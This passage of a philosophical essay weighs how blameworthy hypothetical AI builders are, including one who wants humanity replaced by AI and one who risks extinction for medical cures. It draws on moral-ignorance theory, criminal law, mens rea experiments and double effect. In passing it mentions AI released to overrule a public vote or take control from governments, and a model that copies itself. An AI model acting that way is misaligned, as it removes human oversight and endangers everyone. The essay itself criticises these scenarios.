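*In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (Shiller, 2017) argues that humanity should one day engineer its own extinction to make room for artificial beings with better lives. Shiller assumes that people will be able to build minds with any morally important trait, such as consciousness or the capacity for love, and leave out human defects like ageing and cruelty. He adds the principle that people should greatly improve the lives of future generations when this requires a comparatively small sacrifice, even if it changes who will exist.

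Shiller supports that principle with the example of climate change. Most people think it would be wrong to keep heating the planet for profit, even though the people who later suffered would never have been born under a different policy. No particular person would be worse off, so the objection must be that the choice leads to a future with less well-being. Shiller sees no good reason why well-being should count against making the future worse but not in favour of making it better. He concludes that the "good and decent thing" would be for humanity to step aside, because land and energy are limited and artificial beings could make better use of them.

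A critic can reply that people who inherit a ruined climate will have something to complain about, whereas artificial minds that nobody builds will never exist to complain. Shiller answers that nearly every large policy does some harm in the far future, so almost none would be permissible unless future benefits counted too. This shows that benefits to future beings have some weight, but it doesn't show that they have enough to require humanity to end.

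The main reply is that people are entitled to care more about those they are connected to. Shiller compares attachment to one's own species to biases about sex and race, but AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a commentary attacking the influence of utilitarianism in AI companies, defends such attachments on the grounds that parents reasonably care more for their own children than for strangers. A parent who would not swap her son for a happier boy is not prejudiced against the other boy. This reply seems right, though it would not justify cruelty to artificial minds that already existed.

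Shiller's argument does little to help A, even if he is right about the successor. He says it does not justify forcing replacement on living people, and that humanity could shrink gradually over generations. He also says sceptics may treat the argument as a reason to reject one of its assumptions. As with B's worthy successor, a better replacement would not remove the wrong of killing the people alive now.

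The same is true of taking control away from humans. AI Frontiers describes a scenario in which the public votes to keep humans in control, but utilitarian developers release an AI able to overrule the public because they expect it to govern better. Such developers would have little need to overrule anyone. The commentary also describes a compromise from the philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom in which digital minds get 99.99% of all resources and humans keep the rest. Someone who could get nearly all the value they hoped for without harming anyone would have little justification for killing people to get the last 0.01%.

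### When a sincere mistake excuses

Suppose that A's project is wrong because it may kill everyone, but A sincerely believes it is right. The philosophers Gideon Rosen and Michael Zimmerman argue that mistakes like this often excuse people completely.

The argument that moral ignorance can excuse wrongdoing starts with mistakes of fact. In *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?*, Harman (2011) gives the example of Anne, who spoons cyanide into Bill's coffee thinking it is sugar. It seems that Anne is to blame for poisoning Bill only if she is to blame for her mistake. Rosen thinks moral mistakes work the same way. In *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance*, Rosen (1999) describes a Sumerian lord who keeps slaves at a time when nobody has ever objected to slavery. The lord acts wrongly, but only a "moral genius" could have realised it, so Rosen thinks we should not blame him.

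The same excuse can also cover the earlier mistakes that led to A's belief. Suppose A went wrong by never reading the critics of replacement. A is to blame for the mistake only if A is to blame for not reading them, and to blame for that only if A knew at the time that it was wrong not to. If A didn't know, that was another mistake, and A is to blame for it only if A is to blame for something still earlier. So A is to blame only if the chain leads back to something A did while knowing it was wrong. Philosophers call this clear-eyed akrasia, which means acting against one's own judgement with full awareness. People may rarely do wrong in this way, so most ordinary blame could be unjustified. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), most philosophers take this as a sign that the argument is flawed.

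If Rosen is right, A might be blameless. A isn't as isolated as the Sumerian lord was, since anyone who works on AI can easily find people who object to being replaced. But Rosen would also excuse President Truman for bombing Hiroshima, even if it was wrong, if Truman had first weighed the moral considerations as carefully as such a serious decision required. A may have been just as careful.

Whether D has the same excuse depends on whether D thinks the risk should be taken, which is separate from what D thinks about replacement. D might believe that nobody should take this risk and take it anyway for fame. D would then be the clearest possible case of blame, and worse than A.

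But D might instead believe that the cures justify the risk. Rosen imagines a woman, Bonnie, who takes a taxi that had stopped for someone waiting in the rain with two children. She knows they had a right to it, but thinks other people's interests don't count for much. Rosen argues that Bonnie is also ignorant, because she doesn't know how much those interests matter. If D gives eight billion lives too little weight, D has made a version of Bonnie's mistake and may be excused as well. So Rosen's argument reverses the usual ranking only if D acts against D's own judgement, and otherwise it could excuse them both.

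A's excuse is also weaker if A has doubts. Harman, developing a point made by Alexander Guerrero, describes Alice, who thinks a powder is as likely to be cyanide as sugar and puts it in Bob's coffee anyway. Alice is to blame for poisoning Bob even if she isn't at fault for being unsure. Similarly, if A is only 80% sure that replacement would be good, A can't be excused simply by having believed that the project was right. Weatherson (2014), in *Running risks morally*, rejects this analogy between factual and moral risks. He thinks moral recklessness is not a separate wrong, and that avoiding it would require an unattractive motive, caring about acting morally rather than about the people one might hurt. If he is right, A's doubts don't make A's conduct any worse, but A could still be at fault for endangering everyone.

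### Caring about the wrong things

Harman thinks that Rosen draws the wrong lesson from Anne's mistake. Anne is blameless because she has no idea that she is poisoning anyone, or even risking it. But a slaveholder knows that he is enslaving someone, and Harman thinks that is enough to make him blameworthy even if he believes slavery is permissible. She also suggests that people can be to blame for a false moral belief even if they reached it carefully. Believing that an act is wrong because it hurts someone is one way of caring about the hurt, so failing to believe it can show a lack of care.

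On Harman's account, A and D are both to blame, because A knows that success would kill people and D knows that the project might. If they run the same risk, A seems worse, because A has come to see everyone's death as part of a good outcome, while D still sees it as a strong reason to stop, though not a strong enough one.

Arpaly argues for a similar conclusion in *On Being “Blameless Among One’s Contemporaries”*, using Mark Twain's character Huckleberry Finn. Huck helps Jim escape from slavery although he believes that this is stealing from Jim's owner. When he gets a chance to turn Jim in, he can't bring himself to do it. Arpaly thinks Huck deserves credit, at least if he is responding to Jim's humanity without realising that this is a moral reason.

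Rosen compares moral mistakes with mistakes of fact, but if the two worked the same way, Huck would deserve no credit. A factual mistake can remove credit as well as blame. For example, someone who gives a person helpful vitamins while believing they are poison deserves no credit for helping. Arpaly concludes that moral mistakes work differently, and that even an honest one is no excuse. Zimmerman instead accepts that Huck is blameworthy, which counts heavily against the theory.

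Suppose A is about to give an AI irreversible control, but thinks of a neighbour's children and can't go through with it. A sees this as weakness and is ashamed. On Arpaly's view, A deserves credit for stopping, because A responded to what matters about those children despite A's principles. Those principles would not be a defence if A went ahead.

Weatherson goes further in separating blame from conscience. Russell (2020), reviewing Weatherson's book *Normative Externalism*, quotes him as saying that "what matters is conformity to the actual rules". On this view, the fact that A obeys A's own principles and D breaks D's doesn't affect which of them is worse. That depends on whether the correct moral rules treat aiming at a harm as worse than risking one. If they do, A is worse. If they forbid both equally, A and D may be about equally bad.

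Rosen and his allies object that it is unfair to blame people who, through no fault of their own, see no moral reason to act differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia traces the dispute partly to different ideas of what blame is for. Some philosophers think a person deserves blame only if one could reasonably have expected better of them, while others think blame is a response to the attitude a person's conduct reveals. A's attitude is bad enough to deserve blame on the second view. On the first view, A has a weaker excuse than the Sumerian lord, because the people A would replace can explain to A in person why they object.

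### Comfortable beliefs

A may not have reached this view through argument. The 2025 essay on the memetics of successionism considers people who know the case that advanced AI is dangerous and are working to speed it up. This is uncomfortable for them, because almost everyone wants to think of themselves as good. The prospect of humans becoming obsolete is also sad, and it can clash with a lifelong faith in progress. An idea that makes replacement seem desirable, heroic or inevitable relieves this distress, which helps the idea spread.

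The essay describes a mechanism but gives no data on how particular builders formed their views. One could tell a similar story about people who fear AI, since it may be exciting to feel that one knows a terrible secret. The mechanism also applies to D. The essay lists other thoughts that relieve the same tension, such as that it is better for "the good guys" to build advanced AI, or that the risk isn't very high. D may find these as soothing as A finds the thought of a happier successor.

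Philosophers disagree about when someone is to blame for holding a comfortable belief. Rosen would blame A only if A had at some point knowingly protected the belief, for example by skipping a debate for fear of losing. Michelle Moody-Adams, whom Harman discusses, argues that people who profit from a practice may avoid learning that it is wrong without realising it, and that they can still be to blame. William FitzPatrick similarly considers Mr Potter, a businessman who thinks his ruthless dealings are merely aggressive. He blames Potter if arrogance or laziness kept him from examining that view and he could reasonably have been expected to do better. Neil Levy replies that Potter doesn't see these traits as vices and so, given what he believes, has no reason to correct them.

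Arpaly has a more useful test, because it doesn't require anyone to find the moment when A first looked away. She calls a belief dishonest if the person would not have held it had they cared about the right things. In her example, Solomon grows up in a remote village where he never meets a woman who has studied science or philosophy, and he believes that women are worse at abstract thinking. This is an honest mistake at first, but it is prejudice if he still believes it after studying alongside women at a university. A student who reads Shiller and becomes a successionist before having any stake in AI may be like Solomon in the village. An executive who adopts the view after receiving shares in an AI company, and never asks whether the company's models feel anything, is more like Solomon at the university.

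Arpaly also describes "cover beliefs", which hide a person's real motive. Someone who hates gay people because he thinks homosexuality is a disease will usually find another reason if he gives up that belief. Similarly, if A praises the future happiness of AI, learns that AI probably feels nothing, and then decides that intelligence was what mattered all along, the belief about happiness was probably a cover.

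Colleagues may be poor judges of such a belief. AI Frontiers reports an estimate by Andrew Critch, a researcher at UC Berkeley, that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior, and another 5% because they think it will be fitter to survive. These are one researcher's estimates, and according to the commentary, the utilitarians it names may not endorse extinction. But if Critch is roughly right, many people in the industry will have worked with someone like A and may be used to such views. Arpaly suggests that people find it hard to get angry about behaviour they are used to, and can mistake their lack of anger for a sign that nobody is to blame.

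### Noble motives in court

Criminal law rarely accepts an excuse like A's. If A aims at people's deaths, A acts purposely under the *Model Penal Code*, even if A hopes that good will come of them. In 2010, England's Court of Appeal upheld the murder conviction of Frances Inglis, who had given her severely brain-damaged son a fatal injection of heroin because she believed he was suffering. The court accepted that she had acted out of love, but held that this was not a defence to murder.

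A might argue instead that replacement was the lesser evil, because keeping humanity would deprive countless happier beings of existence. The Code's defence for choosing the lesser evil would not help A, because the court decides which evil is greater, although a defendant's honest beliefs about the facts can count. If defendants made that decision themselves, anyone with sufficiently unusual values could justify their own crimes.

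Rosen notes that traditional insanity tests excuse some people who don't know that what they are doing is wrong, but only if their ignorance comes from a mental disease or defect. A's ignorance comes from a philosophical argument. The legal philosopher Douglas Husak has argued that ignorance of the law should excuse more often than it does, but that wouldn't help A much, since A presumably knows that killing people is illegal.

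A good motive can still reduce a sentence. The Court of Appeal cut Inglis's minimum term from nine years to five. But she believed she was acting for her son's sake, whereas A would be sacrificing people for someone else's sake.

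## How people judge aimed-at, known and risked harm in experiments

The *Model Penal Code* assumes that ordinary people can tell its grades of fault apart, at least with instruction, and would rank them for punishment in the same order as the Code. Psychologists and lawyers have tested both assumptions on several thousand people. Most treated aiming at a harm as worse than risking it, but saw little moral difference between knowing it would follow and taking a serious risk of it.

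### The chairman who didn't care

Someone applying double effect first settles what a person intended and then asks whether the act was permissible. Knobe (2003), in *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, found evidence that moral judgement already affects the first step. He asked 78 people in a Manhattan park to read one of two stories about the chairman of a company. In one, a vice-president tells the chairman that a new programme will raise profits and also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about the harm and just wants as much profit as possible. The programme goes ahead and harms the environment. In the other, the programme helps the environment, and the chairman cares just as little about that. Of those who read about harm, 82% said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally. Only 23% of the others said he had helped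 it intentionally.

Knobe then gave 42 people a story about a lieutenant who sends a squad up a hill without caring what happens to his soldiers. When the order moved them into the enemy's line of fire, 77% said he had put them there intentionally. When it moved them out of the line of fire, 30% said he had done so intentionally. Across both experiments, people gave the harmful leaders an average of 4.8 out of 6 for blame and the helpful ones 1.4 out of 6 for praise.

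The samples were small, but Mott and Solomon (2026), in *Contrasting Guilty Minds*, list several later studies that found the same pattern. Researchers disagree about the cause. Feltz, in *The Knobe Effect*, divides the explanations into those that appeal to our concept of intentional action and those that don't. The effect is less surprising given Mott and Solomon's point that people who call a harmful side effect intentional may still think "knowingly" describes it best. These people need not believe that the chairman was aiming at the harm.

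A developer who tells his safety team "I don't care about that, I want the product" sounds a lot like the chairman. But the chairman is as indifferent as E and almost as certain as C, because the vice-president tells him that the harm will happen. The experiment therefore doesn't show how people would judge E, who sees only a 10% risk, and it shows even less about D, who dreads the result. It does suggest that if a developer brushed aside a harm that was certain to happen, many people would say he intended it, even though his plan would have worked just as well without it.

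This is a problem for anyone who starts a moral argument by treating "intended" as a neutral fact. Suppose two people agree about everything C wants and believes, but one thinks replacement would be terrible and the other is a successionist. If Knobe's effect carries over to this case, the first person will be more likely to say that C intends replacement. If she then argues that C's project is especially wrong because C intends replacement, she has counted the badness of replacement twice.

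A defender of double effect can avoid the circle by dropping the word "intentionally" and asking only whether replacement is C's end or C's means. Knobe himself says that ordinary language does not settle what people really do intentionally. In replying to his critics Adams and Steadman, he noted that they accepted his claim about how people talk. Jurors, however, rely on ordinary language and may not ask the narrower question about ends and means unless a judge spells it out.

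### Means and side effects

Double effect depends on the difference between a harm that someone needs and a harm that someone merely accepts. The chairman experiments don't compare the two, but a footnote in *Sorting Guilty Minds* (Shen, Hoffman and colleagues, 2011) refers to experiments by the psychologists Fiery Cushman, Liane Young and Marc Hauser that do. In a standard pair of cases of this kind, a man diverts a runaway train onto a loop of track to save five people, and it kills one person on the loop. That person's body stops the train in one case, while in the other a heavy object behind him stops it and his death does nothing to save the five.

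Cushman and his co-authors reported in 2006 that people judged harm worse when it was a means than when it was a side effect, but generally didn't mention that difference when explaining their judgements. They were much better at citing another principle they had followed, that harmful actions are worse than harmful omissions.

This gives double effect some support, since people seem to follow the distinction without having been taught it. It also suggests that they would judge the builder who trains his AI system to take control from governments more harshly than D. A sceptic can reply that if people can't explain an intuition, it may be a response to some other feature of the stories. A defender can answer that most people also speak grammatically without being able to state the rules. The experiments don't settle which is right, because both the sceptic and the defender expect people to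 have the intuition and to struggle to explain it.

### Knowing that harm will follow, or risking it

Shen and colleagues tested the Code's grades directly. They wrote thirty short stories about a man called John who causes harm. In one, he drops planks on a bike trail and two cyclists crash. Each story has five versions, one for each of the four grades and one in which John is blameless. Each person read only one version of each story, so nobody could compare the versions of a story.

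In the first experiment, 196 people rated how much John deserved to be punished, from 0 to 9, without seeing any legal definitions. They punished purposeful harm most, negligent harm less and blameless harm least, and this order held for everything from coffee spilled on junk mail to deaths. Knowing and reckless harm came in between, but people hardly distinguished them. The two ratings differed significantly in only six of the thirty stories, and in one of those six, people punished recklessness more. Showing other groups the Code's definitions made no real difference.

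One possible explanation is that people couldn't tell the two states of mind apart. When 201 people tried to match the stories to the definitions, they called reckless stories "knowing" 42% of the time and "reckless" only 40%. They also mistook many negligent stories for reckless ones, even though people consistently punished negligence less.

Ginther and colleagues (2014), in *Language of Mens Rea*, suspected that the wording was partly to blame and ran new experiments with 1,613 people. They first simplified the definitions. For example, they removed "consciously disregards" from the definition of recklessness, because a person who acts knowingly also disregards a risk. The table compares the results.

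| John's state of mind | Correctly identified, Shen and colleagues | Correctly identified, simpler definitions | Average punishment (0 to 9), simpler definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purposeful | 78% | 81% | 5.7 |
| Knowing | 50% | 53% | 4.9 |
| Reckless | 40% | 47% | 4.8 |
| Negligent | 48% | 63% | 3.4 |
| Blameless | 88% | 78% | 1.4 |

Ginther and colleagues then rewrote the reckless stories. Some of the originals had described the harm as "very likely", which is close to knowledge, so the new versions used phrases such as "some risk". With these versions, people identified recklessness correctly 59% of the time, but the gap between their punishments for knowing and reckless harm did not grow. The researchers concluded that people can tell knowing from reckless harm under the right conditions but typically don't think the difference matters much morally.

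If so, most people would disagree with English and American homicide law, which treats a killing as much worse when the killer was certain of the death than when he knew only that there was a risk of it. They might judge C and D similarly. But John never has a good reason for taking the risk in these stories, and D does, so the experiments can't show how far that reason would count in D's favour.

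In earlier experiments, from the early 1990s, Paul Robinson and the psychologist John Darley found by contrast that people assigned more liability for knowing than for reckless conduct in every offence they tested. Their subjects read all the versions of each story together, and Shen and colleagues think this made the differences unusually obvious. A table of six imagined builders has the same effect. Someone who reads only about D may be as harsh as someone who reads only about C, but a person who compares the two may decide that C is worse. Jurors normally see just one defendant and so don't make this comparison. For a moral question, though, the comparison seems the better guide, because it lets people notice a difference and decide whether it matters.

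### Numbers and answer choices

Phrases like "substantial risk" don't specify how likely the harm is. In *When Does Knowledge Become Intent*, Mueller, Solan and Darley (2012) asked how much knowledge of a risk people treat as equivalent to intent. According to Ginther and colleagues, the study's main story was about a worker who is electrocuted while attempting an emergency repair. The researchers varied the employer's estimate of the chance of electrocution from 3% to 100%. Among people who read a reckless version, 35% said the employer had acted intentionally even when the estimate was 3%.

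D's 10% is more than three times as high, so a sizeable minority might say that D intends everyone's death. But Mueller and colleagues also found that people saw an injury as intentional only if the employer knew *how* it would happen. Knowing when also mattered, but knowing who would be hurt did not. D has no clear idea how a superintelligence would kill everyone, so people might judge D more leniently than the employer, although building a machine whose dangers one can't describe is hardly more careful than neglecting faulty wiring.

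Whether people judge that someone caused harm knowingly can depend more on the answers they are offered than on the facts. Mott and Solomon, using data from 2017, told people about Joseph, who steals a car, flees from the police at about ninety miles an hour, crosses to the wrong side of a highway and kills another driver. When 202 people chose how he had caused the death, 73% of those offered "knowingly" or "not knowingly" picked "knowingly". Among those who could also pick "recklessly", only 17% picked "knowingly". In a second experiment, people could answer yes to both words, but the share who said "knowingly" still fell from 58% to 34% when they were also asked about recklessness. A poll on whether AI companies are "knowingly" endangering humanity could likewise produce a large majority or a small minority, depending on the answers offered.

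### Convicting people for what they suspect

*Decoding Guilty Minds* (Ginther, Shen and colleagues, 2018) examines knowledge of facts, which is closer to F's situation. In one of its nine stories, John's uncle, who associates with drug dealers, pays him $100 to take a bag across the Mexican border. John's sister doubts that the bag contains a birthday present, and the uncle winks and says it's just coffee. The bag contains cocaine.

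The researchers first gave people a version of the law that didn't mention any state of mind. Across the nine stories, 88% would convict John if he knew the incriminating fact and 82% if he only thought there was a good chance it was true. Fewer than half would convict him if the possibility had never occurred to him. Another group read a version that required John to act "knowingly" and defined the word, and 81% of them would still convict him if he only thought there was a good chance the fact was true.

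A final experiment suggests how people reconciled this with their instructions. When they simply classified John's state of mind, 18% described the suspicious John as knowing, compared with 33% when they had been told that a conviction required knowledge. As with the chairman, people's views about what John deserved seem to have influenced their judgments about his state of mind. Malle and Nelson (2003) had similarly warned that if the law gives people a definition slightly different from the concept they already use, the everyday concept will interfere with it.

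So if F strongly suspected that a model could copy itself, most people would probably convict F under a law against releasing a model known to have that ability, even without the doctrine of wilful blindness. Real jurors might be more cautious because, unlike the participants in the experiment, they deliberate together and must be sure beyond reasonable doubt. Ginther and colleagues also point out that similar conviction rates don't show that people consider the two defendants almost equally blameworthy. Someone can think that both deserve a conviction but that one deserves a much longer sentence.

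### Testing the builders

None of these experiments asked about the replacement of humanity, and their results are hard to extend to it, partly because punishment scales have a maximum. If John's worst crimes score near the top of a scale from 0 to 9, people might give A, C and D a 9 each because everyone died, even if they thought A was much worse.

The stories also describe harm that has already happened. Kneer and Skoczeń (2022) discuss evidence that people who know a bad outcome occurred think it was more likely all along, and so judge the person who risked it to be more reckless. If D's project kills everyone, nobody will be left to judge D with hindsight. People have to judge D before anything goes wrong, and they may be more lenient than the experiments suggest.

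Shen and colleagues told their subjects what John wanted, but observers of real developers also have to infer what the developers want. Levine, Mikhail and Leslie (2018) propose that when an action has several effects, people rely on assumptions about what others usually intend. Most people have never met a successionist, so they might assume that A wants cures or profit like everyone else, and overlook an aim they would condemn if they knew about it.

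A direct test would describe one builder to each person and keep the total risk of everyone's death at 10%. C's project, for instance, could have a 10% chance of success, with everyone's death almost certain if it succeeded. Researchers could then lower A's risk to 1% and see whether people still blamed A more than D, which would show how much extra risk people consider as bad as a bad aim. They would need to ask separately how much blame the builder deserves and whether anyone should stop the project, because people might blame A more but want both projects stopped. They should also ask what each person thinks of replacement itself. Otherwise they could mistake a successionist's lenient verdict on A for a view about intention when it was a view about whether humanity should survive.

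## Whether intention makes an act wrong or only its author more to blame

Philosophers disagree about whether a builder's intention can do more than affect blame, so that A may not do something that D may.

Suppose A and D have each built the same model, with the same safeguards. A plague is about to kill two billion people. The model has a 90% chance of finding a cure in time and a 10% chance of killing everyone. D releases it to find the cure. A releases it hoping it will kill everyone and leave the world to AI, and would be disappointed if it found a cure instead.

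Assume here that the plague justifies such a risk to everyone, though whether anything could is a separate question. Releasing the model means 800 million expected deaths, and holding it back means two billion, so D may release it. If A has the only copy, and A's intention makes the same release wrong, it seems that A must let two billion people die because A hopes for the wrong outcome.

### Looking at the world

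The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson thought it absurd to make permission depend on intention. *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War* (McMahan, 2009) quotes her example of a pilot who asks whether he may bomb a military target although children will die. It would be strange to answer that he may if he means to destroy the target, but not if he means to kill the children. He would then have to decide by "looking inward for the intention". Thomson thought he should look instead at what the bombs would destroy and whom they would kill. D would likewise want to know how dangerous the model is, how many people the plague will kill, and whether there is a safer way to stop it, and the answers are the same for A.

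T. M. Scanlon discusses another of her examples in his half of Scanlon and Dancy's *Intention and Permissibility*. A dying patient in great pain wants a drug that will kill him but is the only one that will relieve the pain. His doctor dislikes him and relishes the thought of his death. That is a serious fault in the doctor, but Scanlon doesn't think the patient should have to wait until a doctor with better intentions comes on duty. The people dying of the plague could likewise argue that they shouldn't have to wait for a builder with better intentions than A's.

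Scanlon also tries to explain why intention seems to matter. In *Moral Dimensions* (2008), he distinguishes the deliberative use of moral principles, to decide what to do, from their critical use, to criticise how someone decided. If a man breaks a promise to make more money, a critic may fairly complain that he put profit first. But the act was wrong because he had promised, and he should have been thinking about the promise when deciding. Scanlon thinks double effect is tempting because people mistake a criticism of someone's reasoning for the reason the act was wrong.

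He explains terror bombing without mentioning intention. Killing civilians is not a military objective, so nothing justifies the deaths. A raid that destroys a munitions plant and also demoralises the enemy is permissible if it would be permissible as a raid on the plant alone. By that test, A may release the model if releasing it for the cure alone would be permissible. Without the plague, A would have no justification, because making room for AI is not a good enough reason to risk killing people.

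### Meaning and blame

On this view, A's intention still affects what Scanlon calls the meaning of the act, which is the significance that A's willingness to do it for A's reasons has for other people. Lillehammer (2010), in *Scanlon on Intention and Permissibility*, describes a Mafioso who pays for a restaurant meal because he feels like showing off. He has done what he owed the owner, but without respecting him. For Scanlon, blaming someone means changing one's attitude towards them because of what their reasons reveal. If people found out why A had released the model, they could refuse to trust A or work with A again, even though the release had saved two billion lives.

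Scanlon allows that intention sometimes indirectly affects whether an act is permissible. Suppose a woman is telling a close friend how she plans to run for office, and the friend secretly intends to run for the same post. The friend should stop her from saying more, because she would not be sharing her plans if she knew. A commits a similar wrong if A's engineers work nights on the model because they think A wants to cure people. But A could avoid that wrong by telling them the truth, without changing any plans for the release.

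Lillehammer thinks that intention can matter more directly than this. Suppose I tell your friends, truthfully but only to humiliate you, that you were eliminated in the first round of a talent contest. My intention is part of what the act is, and anyone who understands it needs no deeper explanation of why the act was wrong. A defender of double effect could say the same of A's release of the model. Even if everyone survives, A has tried to kill everyone, which D never did. The comparison is imperfect, because humiliating someone consists largely in showing contempt for them, while the model is equally dangerous whoever releases it.

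### What defenders of double effect reply

McMahan points out that people don't have to examine their own intentions to work out what is permissible. A conscientious person usually has no settled intention until they know what they may do. But a terror bomber already has a reason for dropping his bombs and can ask whether he may drop them for that reason. Similarly, A can ask, "May I release the model in order to kill everyone?", and facts about the plague do not settle that question.

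There can also be good reasons to examine one's own intentions. Holton observes that in a war or after a terrorist attack, people may be tempted by policies such as torture that they would have rejected in a calmer moment. Moral resolutions made beforehand help them resist. If D had resolved never to make anyone's death part of a plan, D would need to check each new plan against that resolution, however good the plan's results looked.

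Thomson's hardest case for defenders of double effect is about Alfred, who wants his dying wife to die sooner. He buys what he believes is poison, but it is the only cure for her illness. Thomson says he may surely give it to her. McMahan replies that Alfred may give it to her for an acceptable reason, but not in order to kill her. His unwillingness to act for a better reason doesn't make it permissible to act for the worse one. McMahan admits that Alfred's mistake complicates the case, since he can't give her the drug in order to cure her while he thinks it is poison. A, by contrast, knows about the cure and could release the model for its sake, so double effect does not require A to let two billion people die.

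Scanlon replies that questions of permission apply only to things people can choose, and that people cannot choose what to see as a reason. If A sees no reason to save anyone from the plague, A can't simply decide to see one. McMahan imagines a man who could easily save a stranger's life but cares nothing for her and would gain nothing by it. The only reason to save her is that she will otherwise die, and he can't see that as a reason. On Scanlon's view, he would seem to do nothing wrong by leaving her to die. McMahan thinks we should instead condemn him for not thinking harder, since he is capable of it.

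This seems right, but McMahan's position has an odd consequence. Even if A never comes to care about the plague, everyone else should want the release to go ahead. McMahan accepts something similar about Alfred. If the drug were so rare and expensive that nobody could require Alfred to give it up, McMahan thinks we should encourage him to give it to his wife, even though Alfred would believe he was murdering her. People are responsible mainly for their own intentions, and have comparatively little reason to prevent an act that is wrong only because of someone else's intention. So even if A's intention makes the release impermissible, that alone gives others little reason to stop it.

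Another objection is that the people at risk have nothing to complain about, since A's model is no more dangerous to them than D's. McMahan answers with the case of a man whose enemy is about to murder him. You could stop the murder only by firing a gun whose recoil would break several of your bones, so you may let him die. But you may not shoot him yourself to keep his organs in good condition for transplants, even though he would die at the same time anyway. Most opponents of consequentialism accept this distinction between killing and letting die, although it makes no difference here to how the victim fares. So they can't dismiss intention merely because it makes no difference to the victim.

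McMahan mainly argues that without appealing to intention, it is hard to explain why terrorism is worse than an act of war that kills just as many innocent people. He tests Scanlon's explanation by imagining a country that surrenders automatically if support for its war falls too low in a referendum. A bomber kills enough civilian supporters to bring the vote below the threshold. Most people would condemn him even though he terrorises no one. But McMahan doesn't see how Scanlon could say that a just victory can justify killing civilians alongside a military target and yet not justify killing them directly. He admits that someone designing morality from scratch might not make intention relevant, but argues that its relevance explains many firm convictions more simply than rival accounts do.

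The argument from terrorism does not settle the comparison between A and D. A terror bomber wins the war by killing civilians, so one could condemn him because the benefit comes from their deaths, without appealing to his intention. *Objective Double Effect and the Avoidance of Narcissism* defends a version of double effect along these lines. Such a version would probably treat A and D alike, because nobody's death helps to produce the cure, whoever releases the model.

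Other versions ask whether someone could do the act with a good intention. A's release would be permissible on this test, since D does the same thing with a good intention. Frugé (2018) objects that there is no reason to favour possible good intentions over possible bad ones. If D's intention can make A's release permissible, A's intention should be able to make D's release impermissible, and the theory contradicts itself.

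### Weaker versions of the claim

Like McMahan and Quinn, Wedgwood (2009), in *Degrees of Double Effect*, holds that intending a harm makes it worse to cause that harm, but not always wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that A's intention makes each expected death count double. A's 800 million expected deaths then count as 1.6 billion, still fewer than the plague would kill, so A may release the model too. If the plague would kill only 1.2 billion, D may release it and A may not. On this view, intention can change whether an act is permissible, but only when the decision is fairly close.

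Wołk (2025), in *Thomas M. Scanlon’s Critique of the Doctrine of Double Effect*, reports that Wedgwood also accuses Scanlon of conflating intention with motivation, which includes emotions and wishes. Wołk thinks the charge is misplaced because Scanlon deals with motivation in an earlier book. But the distinction does weaken the example of the spiteful doctor. If she enjoys the thought of her patient's death but intends only to relieve his pain, her case shows only that an ugly feeling doesn't make an act impermissible. A's case is different because A is trying to bring about everyone's death.

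Scanlon claims that defenders of double effect confuse bad reasoning with wrong action. Wołk discusses two imaginary pilots from Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen who cast doubt on this claim. The first would profit from a terror raid but kills civilians only to end the war and keep the total death toll down. The second bombs a munitions factory without caring about the civilians who will die. The second pilot reasons worse, but defenders of double effect would allow his raid and forbid the first pilot's. They would likewise judge A's release more strictly than E's, even if A grieved for humanity and E felt nothing.

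Elster (2012), in *Scanlon on Permissibility and Double Effect*, takes the middle position that double effect may be invalid as it stands but that Scanlon leaves out a requirement. An agent must believe that her act will have certain consequences and that they can justify it. D believes this about the cure. A could meet the requirement while hoping for the other outcome, if A also believed that the release would lead to the cure and that the cure would justify it. A would fail the requirement if A thought that saving people had no value.

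### Why intending harm might be specially wrong

*It's Not the Thought that Counts* (Markoč 2016) argues, in agreement with Thomson and Scanlon, that intentions do not in themselves affect whether an act is permissible. Markoč finds the best-known arguments for this view flawed, and considers the strongest evidence for it to be that nobody has successfully explained why intention should matter.

Moschella (2023), in *Contextualizing, Clarifying, and Defending the Doctrine of Double Effect*, offers an explanation from the natural law tradition. In this tradition, life, knowledge and friendship are among the basic human goods, and it is always unreasonable to choose to damage one, even as a means to something else. Moschella gives three reasons why the absolute ban covers only intended damage:

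- Choosing shapes the person who chooses. Someone who intends a death sets their will on it and becomes a killer in a way that someone who accepts it as a side effect need not.
- People fully control what they choose, but the further effects of their actions also depend on other causes and other people.
- Nobody can avoid all unintended damage. Even an academic who skips dinner with friends to finish a paper does some harm to the friendship.

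The last reason explains why there can't be an absolute ban on unintended harm, but not why there should be one on intended harm. The first seems to be about what kind of person A becomes, which Scanlon would assess when deciding whether to blame A. *Intention, Character, and Double Effect* responds that people have a closer relation to the effects they intend than to side effects, and so sometimes act wrongly by intending a bad effect. Moschella goes further and denies that anyone can identify an act without knowing its intention. Shooting an attacker is self-defence if the aim is to stop him and homicide if the aim is to rid the community of him. But she says that double effect stands or falls with natural law theory, so her explanation gives someone who rejects that theory little reason to change their mind about A.

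Roughley's *The Double Failure of 'Double Effect'* contains an objection to her second reason, about control. He thinks defenders of double effect confuse two claims, both of which he rejects: that an unintended harm is easier to permit, and that a person is less responsible for it.

He argues that responsibility depends on control, and that people have more control over a result the more likely they think their act is to produce it, unless something compels them. Wanting the result does not make them more responsible. Intention only seems to matter because people usually aim at things they have a fair chance of achieving, while side effects may be very unlikely. When the probabilities are equal, that difference disappears. A and D both expect a 10% chance of killing everyone, so by this reasoning they would be equally responsible if it happened.

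As for permission, Roughley argues that an act isn't justified just because the person doing it thinks it is. D releases the model because D thinks the cure justifies the risk. If it does, the value of the cure permits the release, and if it doesn't, D is mistaken. Either way, D's state of mind doesn't affect whether the release is permissible.

This argument is strong when applied to permission but less convincing when applied to blame, because people blame others for their reasons as well as for how much control they had. A and D have equal control over whether eight billion people face this danger, but only A counts their deaths as a success.

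### Changing only the intention

Many people feel sure that the terror bomber does something worse than the tactical bomber. Uwe Steinhoff, whose criticisms Moschella sets out, thinks this is because the usual examples differ in more than intention. He proposes two cases that differ only in intention. In both, a private person with a just cause throws a grenade at a mark on the ground in front of a pedestrian. In one he intends the pedestrian to die, and in the other he only foresees the death. Steinhoff sees no difference in how justifiable the two acts are.

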